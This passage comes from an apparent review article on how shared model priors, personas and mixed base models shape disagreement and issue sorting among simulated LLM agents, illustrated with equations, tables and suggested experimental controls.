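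Six models are also too few to tell which properties of a model keep its agents divided. Agents running on newer models do not consistently agree more. GPT-4.1 agents stayed more divided than those on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Sonnet 5 agents stayed more divided than those on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Size was not a reliable predictor either among the small models that Dhayalkar tested. Populations running on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rejected false claims, while those on the 7-billion-parameter version came to believe them.

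## What a shared prior does to disagreement

Agents that run on the same base model have a shared prior, which is the stance on each issue that the model's training tends to pull them all toward. The amount of disagreement left for homophily to sort depends on how strong this pull is.

### Measuring the pull

Probine and colleagues measured the pull by testing which terms a classical model needs to predict discussions among LLM agents. Groups of 30 agents, each group running on a small version of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. For each combination of LLM and topic, the researchers fitted their equations to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. They started from DeGroot averaging and added different combinations of three terms: attachment to the initial stance (as in Friedkin-Johnsen), homophily, and a pull toward a single stance,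 the same for all agents, which they call a bias.

The bias improved the predictions far more than the other terms did. It cut the cumulative error in the average stance by up to 88 per cent, while attachment to the initial stance made almost no difference. Some of the best predictions came from equations that left out peers.

The homophily term gives less weight to contacts whose stances are far from the agent's own. It reduced the error in the average stance by up to 15 per cent without the bias, but once the bias was included it changed the error by no more than about 2 per cent, sometimes for the worse. The homophily term had probably been making up for the missing bias.

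This result does not show that LLM agents are indifferent to whom they talk to. These agents could not choose their contacts, so the term could only measure whether an agent gave more weight to posts it agreed with. Even that is hard to detect once stances have converged, because all of an agent's contacts then hold stances about equally close to its own.

The fitted weights show how little the initial stances counted. Each agent's next stance is a weighted average of four things, and the ranges cover the three topics:

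| Model | Own last stance | Contacts | Initial stance | Bias | Stance the bias pulls toward (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Qwen3 | 0.61 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.20 to 0.27 | 0.49 to 0.64 |

The bias may reflect more than the model's training. Probine and colleagues note that it includes the effect of anything that influences all agents alike, including the prompt and the program that scored the posts. When they compared the program's scores with their own ratings of 100 posts, the scores were less reliable for sceptical posts than for strongly supportive ones. If the program scored sceptical posts as milder than they were, agents would seem to drift toward support even if their stances hadn't changed.

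Adding the bias to the Friedkin-Johnsen equation also made it worse at predicting how far apart the agents stayed. The error in the predicted variance increased by 6 to 21 per cent across all nine combinations of model and topic. So the fitted equations describe how the average stance moves much better than they describe the remaining disagreement, and the disagreement matters more for sorting.

### Why a common pull cannot align two issues

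The effect of a common pull on disagreement follows from the equation itself. Without the homophily term, agent i's stance z changes according to

zᵢ(t + 1) = a Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + c zᵢ(0) + k b, with a + c + k = 1.

Here a is the weight on the stances an agent hears, including its own last one, c is the weight on its initial stance, and k is the weight on the shared prior b. Subtracting the equation for another agent, m, gives

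zᵢ(t + 1) − zₘ(t + 1) = a Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − wₘⱼ) zⱼ(t) + c [zᵢ(0) − zₘ(0)].

The prior b drops out because it is the same for both agents. On a chart with one issue on each axis and a dot for each agent, the prior moves every dot in the same direction by the same amount, so the correlation doesn't change. Suppose a model leans towards gun control and a carbon tax. Its agents will on average come to favour both, but an agent's stance on guns won't predict its stance on the tax any better than it would without the prior.

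The weight k still matters, though, because the three weights must add up to 1. Whatever goes to the prior is no longer available to the terms that keep agents apart. Consider two camps that hear only their own members, each of which agrees internally. The gap d between them follows

d(t + 1) = a d(t) + c d(0),

and settles at c/(c + k) of its initial size. Without a prior, the whole gap survives. If the prior has as much weight as the initial stance, half of it survives, and if the initial stance has no weight, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − k per round until nothing is left.

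Contact between the camps can only reduce the gap further, so c/(c + k) is an upper limit on the fraction of the widest difference in a population that can last. With the weights Probine and colleagues fitted, this limit is at most 12 per cent. Their agents probably stayed further apart than this, since the equation leaves out random variation between posts. But variation that is independent for each issue adds spread without adding correlation.

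A shared prior can also weaken the alignment between issues that comes from the network. In the earlier example of four agents in two pairs, who kept some attachment to their initial stances, the correlation between the issues settled at 0.43. If a shared prior takes 20 per cent of the weight, in equal proportion from the other two terms, the correlation settles at 0.32, because agents give less weight to their contacts, whose influence had aligned the issues.

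### What happens to camps that avoid each other

Bounded confidence protects camps from each other, but it can't protect them from a pull that acts on both. Suppose two camps are 1.0 apart and agents ignore anyone more than 0.4 away. Under the classical rule, the camps would never meet. Now let a shared prior close 10 per cent of each agent's distance to b in every round, with no attachment to initial stances. The gap after t rounds is 0.9ᵗ:

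| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the camps | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

In round 9 the gap falls below the threshold. The camps then begin to influence each other and merge, although no agent has heard an argument from the other side before then. If the camps also differed on a second issue, stances on the two issues would be perfectly correlated up to that round. A study that stopped after eight rounds would therefore report sorting, while a longer one would report consensus.

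Attachment to initial stances could prevent the merger. The gap stays above 0.4 if c/(c + k) is greater than 0.4, so the initial stance must have more than two-thirds of the prior's weight. In the fits by Probine and colleagues, it never had more than about one-seventh of the prior's weight.

The prior's position determines which camp moves more. Say the camps start at 0.5 and −0.5 and the prior is at 0.6. The first camp hardly moves, while the second crosses the midpoint in round 6. Every agent is then in favour, so a researcher who records stances only as "for" or "against" would find no disagreement left to correlate, even though the gap is still 0.53, more than half its original size.

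A softer preference for similar partners also weakens as stances converge. Suppose an agent weights each possible partner by exp(−3d), where d is the distance between their stances. A partner with the same stance has a weight of 1 and an opponent at distance 1 has a weight of 0.05, so an agent choosing between the two would pick the like-minded partner 95 per cent of the time. If the prior reduces the opponent's distance to 0.2, the opponent's weight rises to 0.55 and the agent picks the like-minded partner only 65 per cent of the time. Under the same rule, the agent now has over a third of its conversations with the other camp, which brings the camps closer still.

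This feedback depends on agents judging similarity by absolute distance. An agent that always picks the closest available candidate would stay just as selective as the differences shrank, provided it could still detect them.

### When the remaining differences are too small to measure

Even if some sorting survives, researchers may be unable to see it. Random errors in scoring stances reduce the correlation they observe. If the true stances have standard deviation s on both issues and the errors have standard deviation e and are independent, then

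observed correlation = true correlation × s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose stances on two issues have a true correlation of 0.6 and are measured with errors of 0.1. The observed correlation is 0.58 when the spread on each issue is 0.5, but only 0.12 when a shared prior has reduced the spread to 0.05, even though the stances are as well sorted as before. Among 100 agents, a correlation of 0.12 could easily be chance.

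If the errors were independent, averaging 16 readings of each stance would reduce the error to 0.025 and bring the observed correlation back up to 0.48. Averaging would not remove a consistent error, such as scoring every post by a talkative agent as more extreme than it is.

An error of 0.1 is also optimistic. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), a study with solo controls, compared its scoring program with a human reader on 1,473 texts. On a seven-step scale from −1 to 1, the program's label matched the reader's in 62 per cent of cases and was within one step in 92.5 per cent. If the human labels were correct, the program's typical error was at least 0.26.

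### The same agents in groups and alone

Fadel and colleagues mainly asked how much more disagreement a group loses than its members would lose alone. Each population had 25 agents, each with a job, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned stance. Twelve started on each side of the issue and one was neutral. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction for ten rounds.

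In the solo runs, the same agents wrote a reply every round but could reread only their own previous reply. This is a better control than the one Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used for electric-vehicle subsidies, which removed writing as well as reading. Group and solo runs shared the same first round, so any difference between them arose later. The average variance of stances started at 0.573 and ended as follows:

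| Condition | Contacts per agent | Variance in round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small-world network | 6 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended with less variance in their stances than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because each solo run served as the control for three group runs, but the count was the same for the stances that agents declared themselves. Reading what peers wrote clearly reduced disagreement. However, about half of the loss in variance also occurred in the solo runs, so a researcher without those runs would have attributed all of it to peers.

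Nearly all of the solo loss happened between the first and second rounds, after which the variance stayed between 0.31 and 0.33, so it does not look like a steady pull. The standard deviation settled at about 75 per cent of its initial value, which in the equation would give initial stances roughly three times the weight of the prior. Probine and colleagues found that initial stances had almost no weight, although agents in both experiments saw their assigned stance in every prompt. The prompt may also account for part of the early drop. Only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of wording to stance, so some agents may have toned down their language afterwards.

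The groups became more extreme on average instead of settling on a compromise. Their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, whereas it fell to 0.60 among solo agents. In 53 of the 108 group runs, all the agents that still held a stance were on the same side, and in 21 of those, every agent ended at the same extreme.

Agents seem to have reinforced one another's views, as in the model by Baumann and colleagues, but they usually formed one camp instead of two. Only two runs ended with at least seven agents holding firm views on each side. Averaging can't explain why agents became more extreme, because a population balanced around neutral would end near neutral. A shared prior can't explain it either unless the prior is extreme, and then solo agents should have become more extreme too.

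A slight lean in the model could plausibly decide which side wins such a contest, but Fadel and colleagues did not check whether the winning side matched the answer each model gives when asked directly. If repeated runs on the same model and topic always ended on the same side, the prior would be the likely cause, but if the winner varied, chance would be more likely.

The agents could not choose their contacts, so these runs resemble those in which Piao and colleagues switched off partner choice and one camp took three-quarters of the population. Partner choice might have protected the smaller side here too. Each population also discussed only one topic, so sorting across issues can't be measured.

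Fadel and colleagues then tried to preserve disagreement by changing the discussion. In the most effective of three methods, they hid speakers' names, grouped the arguments by side, and asked each agent for its view twice, with the sides in a different order each time. An agent's stance changed only if both answers moved in the same direction. Agents that had stopped changing also had to answer a devil's advocate. The average final variance doubled, from 0.113 to 0.226, and the number of runs that ended on one side fell from 53 to 5. But in most runs the variance still halved within ten rounds, usually about one round later than before. The scoring program also determined which changes counted, so the measured benefit may be somewhat too large.

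### Different models, different priors

Models may differ more in which answers their priors favor than in how strongly those priors influence their answers. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its top five diagnoses, read one other agent's answer, and revised its own over five rounds. Under the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion change, no agent's probability for a disease could rise above the highest initial value in the group. In one run on Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's initial value.

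To account for such cases, Pokharel and Dantu gave every agent a hidden anchor, a set of probabilities that pulls on it whatever its neighbour says. They estimated the anchors from the discussions:

| Model | Strength of the pull | Typical distance of the anchor beyond the initial answers | Runs that went beyond the initial answers by more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 77% |
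| Qwen3 32B | 0.36 | 0.10 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.34 | 0.10 | 27% |

The pull is nearly equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's anchors are far from where its agents started. By the argument above, equally strong pulls would shrink disagreement by about the same amount, and the anchor's location would determine which side loses.

The evidence for the anchors is strong for only one model, Llama. Pokharel and Dantu used the equations to predict discussions that the equations had not been fitted to. The anchor explained 44 per cent of the variation in Llama's changes, compared with about 5 per cent for the classical rules. It did no better than those rules for Qwen, and much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

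The task also had right answers, unlike a dispute about immigration. If two doctors each give a diagnosis a 60 per cent chance for different reasons, both may sensibly become more confident after sharing those reasons. The agents could similarly have moved beyond their initial answers by pooling evidence, even with no hidden anchor. A political issue would better test whether the model's training supplies such an anchor.

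A much simpler experiment compared the prior directly with the influence of neighbours. In De Nobili (2026), *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, agents on a square grid saw whether each of their four neighbours was in the state "yes" or "no" and then chose a state for themselves. De Nobili fitted the equation

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Js),

where s is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, h is the agent's own preference for "yes", and J is the influence of a neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B was the most responsive of three small models, and even for that model h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35 at the lowest level of randomness.

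De Nobili concludes that the preference outweighs social influence by about eight to one and calls the result "consensus by shared preference". That ratio is for a single neighbour, so four neighbours who agree have half as much effect as the preference. By this equation, an agent whose four neighbours all answer "no" would still answer "yes" 94 per cent of the time. The figures don't carry over to political issues, because the agents were choosing only between the words "yes" and "no", and changes to the prompt could alter the balance dramatically.

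### Larger groups leave less to chance

A solo control can miss a bias that appears only when agents interact. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied a game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) in which random pairs of agents each pick one of two words and earn points if they match. Agents remember their last five encounters, and after enough rounds the whole population usually settles on one word. For the larger populations, the researchers replaced live agents with each model's stored probabilities of choosing a word after every possible history.

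Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that agents had at the start, but it could also create a preference where they had none or reverse an existing one. On GPT-4o, for instance, single agents were neutral between the words "White" and "African". The share of populations that settled on "African" grew with their size:

| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that settled on "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

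Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet populations of six or more favoured "gay". In such cases, how the members behave alone doesn't show which way the group will drift.

Small groups behave less predictably because a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome, while luck averages out in a large group. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a similar effect in populations choosing between two options, where the shift to a shared choice sharpens as the population grows. Flint and colleagues found that two agents were enough to make the outcome certain in some cases, while others needed about 10,000.

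These agents earned points for agreeing, unlike agents in a political discussion. But if stances behave similarly, repeating a run to see whether the same stances go together will give results that are harder to interpret in small groups. When the collective bias is weak, the pairing in a small group could vary as much as it does when camps line up by chance. If one pairing appeared in 72 per cent of runs, as "African" did with ten agents, researchers would need about 40 runs to have a good chance of distinguishing it from an even split. In a population of 1,000, the same bias might be obvious after a few runs.

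### When disagreement survives the prior

The argument that a shared prior gradually removes disagreement assumes that initial stances have little influence. Strong personas can increase that influence, as with the committed agents of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, who all kept their sides when alone. Even in the runs with milder personas, a pull toward one common stance best described only one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule, in which agents stay attached to their initial stances, best fitted GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These fits treated attachment and a common pull as alternatives, so a weaker pull may also have been present. Probine and colleagues allowed for both at once.

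Some models may also push agents outwards. Claude Sonnet 5 agents were best described by a rule that drives them towards the ends of the scale, and GPT-4.1 agents moved apart even when alone. Such a push preserves disagreement, but it doesn't link the issues if it acts on each one separately.

The prior is a more serious problem for the argument when it pulls some agents harder than others, because it then no longer cancels when one agent's stance is subtracted from another's. Unequal pulls can produce a correlation between issues without any conversation. Suppose initial stances on two issues are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's prior is 0.6 on both. If half the agents keep their stances and the other half drift all the way to the prior, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.42, because the agents that drifted now favour both proposals while the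 rest are scattered around neutral.

Fadel and colleagues used a mixture of this kind. Of their 25 agents, 13 were instructed to favour information that supports their beliefs and the other 12 were not. If the agents had discussed two topics, their stances on the two could have shown some correlation even in the solo runs. Populations that mix base models can have the same problem.

Additional training can also give agents different priors. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* describes five versions of the model Mixtral, each trained further on Telegram messages with a different view of climate change. The stance an agent drifted toward shifted with the view in its training messages. The version trained on the strongest rejection of climate action drifted toward a negative stance, while ordinary models that were only prompted to take that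 view did not. Agents with priors this different could disagree indefinitely.

Finally, a prior may be too weak to matter much. The same study had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics, from vaccines to whether pizza is better than sushi, and estimated how much the model's default view and the other agent each contributed to every change of stance. The default view mattered most for the four open models. The other agent tended to matter more for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and pairs on Grok stayed about as far apart as they had started. These two models also changed their stances least, so the other agent mattered more partly because the prior was weak, not because the agents were easy to persuade.

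The prior's location also varied by topic. It was close to one end of the scale for questions with a scientific consensus and closer to neutral for matters of taste. An experiment on sorting could use this variation by first running solo agents on many issues and keeping only the issues on which they hold their assigned stances. There would then be at least some disagreement that homophily could affect.

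## Correlated stances that come from personas and base models

LLM agents' stances can be correlated across issues before the agents interact. One persona can shape an agent's answers on many issues, and if a population runs on several base models, each model can have its own set of stances. A correlation at the end of a run therefore can't show an effect of partner selection unless it is compared with the correlation at the start.

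### How closely answers follow a persona

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona included one respondent's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the importance that respondent attached to 21 values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. The personas did not include party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini took on each persona and answered 15 attitude questions on subjects from immigration to religion. Suchecki and Florès then compared these answers with the real respondent's.

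They then tested how well the persona predicted the answers:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explained, as a fraction of human variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance the persona explained, as a fraction of each source's own variance | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Effective number of dimensions, out of 15 | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

People who share a profile still disagree about a great deal, much more than LLM respondents with the same profile do. The LLMs' answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for the profile (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than with the particular person's own answer (0.28 and 0.26).

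The models answered each question in a separate call, so they could not see their earlier answers and make the next one fit. Any correlation between two answers had to come through the persona. Suppose each answer consists of a part that the persona determines and a remainder unrelated to anything else. The correlation between questions k and l is then

r(k, l) = ρ √(R²ₖ R²ₗ),

where R² is the fraction of a question's own variance that the persona explains, and ρ is the correlation between the two parts that the persona determines. If ρ is 0.5 and both questions have the average R², the persona produces a correlation of about 0.10 among people, 0.35 for Gemini and 0.37 for GPT-5-mini. (People's answers can also be correlated for reasons the persona leaves out, such as loyalty to a party.)

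The models may also increase ρ by relying on the same few values for several questions. In GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of what the persona attributes explained, compared with 14 per cent in people's answers. It was also the most important attribute in GPT-5-mini's answers about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group. For people, country of residence was the best predictor on both questions. An agent whose persona values equal treatment is therefore likely to favour both redistribution and immigration, even if it never meets an ally who holds both views.

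Removing the obvious cues from the persona is only a partial remedy. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes for each question, the persona explained about half as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. The model then relied on a few of the remaining attributes.

### From dimensions to correlations

The effective number of dimensions in the table is the participation ratio,

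PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. It would be 15 if all the questions were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It also reveals how strong the correlations are. For K questions, the eigenvalues add up to K, and their squares add up to K + K(K − 1) times the mean squared correlation. Therefore

PR = K / [1 + (K − 1) × mean r²].

Solving for r gives a typical (root-mean-square) correlation between two attitudes of 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The correlations for the LLM respondents are nearly twice as high as for people, even without any discussion among the LLMs.

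Some of this increase may come from questions on the same subject, since three of the 15 were about trust in other people and two were about immigration. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, separated related issues from unrelated ones. They gave three models personas based on respondents to three US surveys, this time including party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's answers. In the two surveys with several questions per subject, the difference was smaller for questions on the same subject, where the models' answers were 1.2 to 2.4 times as correlated as people's.

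GPT-6.1 Sol had the strongest correlations between unrelated issues, but it answered all of a persona's questions in a single call, so it could have adjusted its answers to fit together. The other two models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, could not do this, and their correlations were still 1.6 to 3.2 times as strong as people's.

Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt that found the same problem in simulated professional philosophers, whose answers correlated too strongly across questions. Further training the model to prefer some answers over others only partly corrected this.

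### Too strong on average, but in the wrong places

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. Its simulated respondents largely failed to reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey. The researchers used a small model, Phi-3, to represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. In one version, they named the group in the prompt, and in the other, they used variants of the model trained on Reddit posts by members of the group. They calculated each group's average answer to every question and correlated the questions across the ten groups.

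To compare the results with human data, they correlated the models' list of correlations with the human list. The correlation was 0.158 for the prompted model and 0.090 for the trained variants, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. When they combined questions into 12 broad topics, it rose to 0.240 for the prompted model and fell to about zero for the trained variants.

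This is consistent with the finding that LLM respondents' stances are too strongly correlated, because correlations can be too strong on average and also be strongest between the wrong issues. Suppose three pairs of issues correlate at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 among people, and at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 among agents. The agents' correlations are three times as strong on average, but the correlation between the two lists is −0.87, because the pair most correlated among people is the least correlated among agents.

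The studies also measured correlations at different levels. Williams and colleagues drew the answers to each question independently, so no simulated individual had a full set of answers, and they could measure only whether group averages moved together. Suchecki and Florès, like Bang and colleagues, correlated the answers of individual respondents. The small model may also have contributed to the poor match.

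Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, compared nine models with human data and found that the models often answered too consistently and changed how traits were related to one another. On some issues there may be no correlation to measure, because every simulated respondent gives the same answer. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), eight survey questions had a standard deviation of exactly zero in both simulated samples.

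For experiments on partner choice, the misplaced correlations matter as much as the strong ones. If models link issues in ways that people do not, an unusual pairing of views could have been there from the start. Researchers who assume that only conventional pairings come from the model could therefore wrongly attribute an unusual one to discussion.

### Stable exceptions instead of noise

Researchers usually make simulated respondents less uniform by increasing the randomness of their answers, telling them to hold mixed views or giving them life stories. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weakened correlations mainly by making answers less stable. On Qwen3.8, two answers to the same question from one persona could fall on opposite sides of the scale 15 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people, who answered ten days apart. In a simulated discussion, such random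 switches could easily be mistaken for persuasion.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona latent predispositions, which are lasting differences from others on its political side. The program randomly assigns each persona a level of political engagement, an importance for each of six values, and deviations from the party line. A Democrat's persona might include views on climate policy that are "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics". Personas with little interest in politics have more deviations, because researchers have long found that less engaged voters form their opinions issue by issue. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts them to match published survey totals.

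At roughly human levels of consistency, standard personas on Qwen3.8 showed correlations between unrelated issues 1.66 times as strong as people's. With latent predispositions, the ratio was 1.10. On Gemma 4, where both kinds of persona were at least as consistent as people, the ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.30. The excess correlation returned when Bang and colleagues removed the deviations from the party line.

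The correlations still did not fully match those among real people. On Qwen3.8, the error in the correlation matrix was 1.68, whereas two samples of real people differed by 1.10. With GPT-6.1 Sol, an instruction to hold mixed views produced a smaller error than latent predispositions when both methods matched survey totals within each party. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each exception to every question on a subject, which made its answers within subjects too uniform.

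Such personas would give a simulated discussion a more realistic starting point, but the agents' stances would still be correlated. Bang and colleagues tested the personas on surveys, so it is unclear whether the exceptions would survive conversation. If a Democratic agent with unusual views on climate mostly talks to other Democrats, it will usually be in the minority on that issue and could conform to the majority view. This would increase sorting through real social influence, which researchers could detect by tracking the exceptions from round to round.

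### Models with different bundles of stances

When all agents run on one model, its prior pulls them towards the same stances. Agents running on different models can have different priors, which often conflict. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that nine models often took opposing stances on 24 political issues. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's average was slightly, but not significantly, right of centre.

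An average across issues can hide large differences between them. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to answer survey questions as US voters and compared their answers with those of 60,000 real voters. Most models held strongly partisan positions, in combinations that differed from model to model. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Of the eight models compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate.

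The models still had much in common. About half of their positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the models in three families were mostly near the political centre. Tuning moved all three families to the left and made their positions more consistent across issues. Two tuned models may therefore differ clearly on some issues and hardly at all on others.

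To see how such differences create sorting, take 100 agents, half on model X and half on model Y. On each of two unrelated issues, 80 per cent of the X agents and 20 per cent of the Y agents are in favour. Within each model, an agent's stance on one issue is unrelated to its stance on the other:

| | For both | For A only | For B only | Against both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
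| Model Y | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Whole population | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 0.36 |

The base model is a common cause of both stances. An agent that favours A probably runs on X, and agents on X tend to favour B. More generally, if a share p of agents run on X, the difference between the models adds

p(1 − p) × Δ_A × Δ_B

to the covariance of the two issues, where Δ_A and Δ_B are the differences between the models' average stances. With stances coded as +1 and −1, both differences are 1.2 here, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.36. Each issue has a variance of 1, so this is also the correlation.

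The formula shows that the models must differ on both issues to produce any sorting, and that they can pair issues in unconventional ways. Claude was more conservative than Gemini on abortion but less conservative on climate. If agents kept these positions in a mixed population, those who were more liberal on abortion would tend to be more conservative on climate, the reverse of the usual American pairing.

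Stances could correlate even because models have different habits of answering. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models responded to 107 propositions from Swedish politics. GPT was mostly neutral on 77 of them, while Grok mostly agreed with 50. If a population mixed the two models and researchers coded every stance as agreement with a proposition, stances on any two propositions that Grok agrees with and GPT is neutral on would correlate positively, even if one proposition was left-wing and the other right-wing.

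### Clusters without influence

If the agents in the example don't influence one another and each picks a random partner that agrees with it on both issues, about 75 per cent of partners will run on the same model as the agent that picked them, compared with 49 per cent if each agent picks anyone at random. The network will have two clusters, one mostly for both proposals and the other mostly against both. The correlation between the stances will stay at 0.36, as it was before anyone chose a partner, even though the clusters look like what we would expect if homophily had sorted the agents.

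Agents don't have to compare every stance for this to happen. If they choose partners only by agreement on A, about 67 per cent of partners run on the same model, and 56 per cent also agree on B, compared with 49 per cent of random partners.

The agents could also cluster by model because they prefer a certain style of writing. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, trained a program to recognise which of five models had written a post, with 92 per cent accuracy. They simulated a social platform with two to four models at a time and rotated the personas among the models, so that differences in who received comments could not simply be due to one model having more interesting personas.

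They compared the share of comments that went from agents on model X to posts by agents on model Y with the share to expect from random mixing:

H(X→Y) = observed share / expected share − 1.

Differences in popularity explain most of the pattern in which agents commented on whose posts. Gpt-oss agents commented on posts by other gpt-oss agents 44 per cent more than expected (H = 0.44), but agents on all the models favoured gpt-oss posts, with an average H of 0.39. Researchers who looked only at comments within gpt-oss would have mistaken this popularity for homophily. Posts by Magistral agents received fewer comments than expected from agents on every model, including Magistral.

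The base model's effect grew as the population became more mixed. With two models, the base model explained 10.2 per cent of the variance in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6 per cent. With four, the base model explained 31.7 per cent and the persona 5.6 per cent. The platform ranked posts partly by their number of comments, which could have amplified an early lead, although gpt-oss was already ahead in the first quarter of the runs and its lead shrank slightly later. Roytburg and Ippolito did not measure stances, so their runs cannot show whether attention to one model's posts spreads that model's views. If it does, the population could move towards the popular model's set of stances instead of forming two camps.

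### Controls before and during a run

The simplest control is to measure every stance at round zero, before any agent has read a message. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) did this for single medical statements. They asked each of 48 agents whether a statement was correct before showing it what its neighbours believed, then followed the agents for ten rounds. They also varied the agents' roles and base models separately. Assigning random roles, such as chemist or mathematician, had little effect on how much agreement grew, but introducing specialised models changed it substantially. Agents with the same role and model started out identical. Repeating the check on several unrelated issues would give the starting correlation between stances.

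But one answer per issue may not be enough, because random variation in the answers lowers the measured correlation, just as scoring errors do. Suppose half of the variance in answers to each question is random at first, but only a tenth is random later, when agents can read their own posts and answer more consistently. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear to rise from 0.25 to 0.45 without any influence from peers. Asking each question several times at round zero would show how much of a later increase could come from consistency alone.

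A second control is to assign the stances independently. In a population of 80 agents on two models, ten agents on each model could receive each of the four combinations of stances on two issues. The assigned stances would then have zero correlation overall and within each model. The agents must also express their assigned stances, and they may not. Alali and colleagues found two issues on which no prompting technique changed the models' stances, and models differed in how easily their stances on other issues changed.

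Each persona should include a stance on every issue the researchers intend to measure. In *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024), agents played real people and answered questions on 64 topics. Demographic details alone hardly brought their answers closer to those of the people they played. Adding one of the person's beliefs helped on topics that survey respondents tended to link to that belief, but not on others. An agent given a stance on gun control but none on abortion may therefore express whatever view on abortion the model associates with that stance.

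Personas built from real posts can also make agents too partisan. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models reply to posts as 1,186 real users of X. When the prompt included a user's earlier posts instead of just a political label, agents playing neutral users often became partisan. With DeepSeek, the share of neutral replies for these users fell from 71 to 13 per cent. Nudo and colleagues did not test correlations between issues, but agents that exaggerate a party identity are likely to follow the party line on more issues.

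Even if assigned stances are uncorrelated at round zero, a population that mixes base models can become sorted during the run because the models have different priors. If the agents drift until 80 per cent of those on model X and 20 per cent of those on model Y favour each proposal, as in the earlier example, the correlation between stances on different proposals rises from 0 to 0.36 without any discussion.

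Researchers can detect this by calculating the correlation separately within each base model, or by subtracting each model's average from its agents' stances before correlating them. Both methods give zero in the example. Chance correlations are larger in these smaller groups, with a standard deviation of 0.14 when 50 agents share a model.

The within-model correlation can also miss sorting. If agents mostly talk to others on the same model, they may persuade one another until every agent on model X supports both proposals and every agent on model Y opposes both. The whole population is then perfectly sorted, but there is no within-model correlation to measure because stances don't vary within either model. A solo control, in which agents with the same mixture of models and personas answer without talking to each other, would show how much of that division came from discussion.

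## LLM agents with stances on several topics at once

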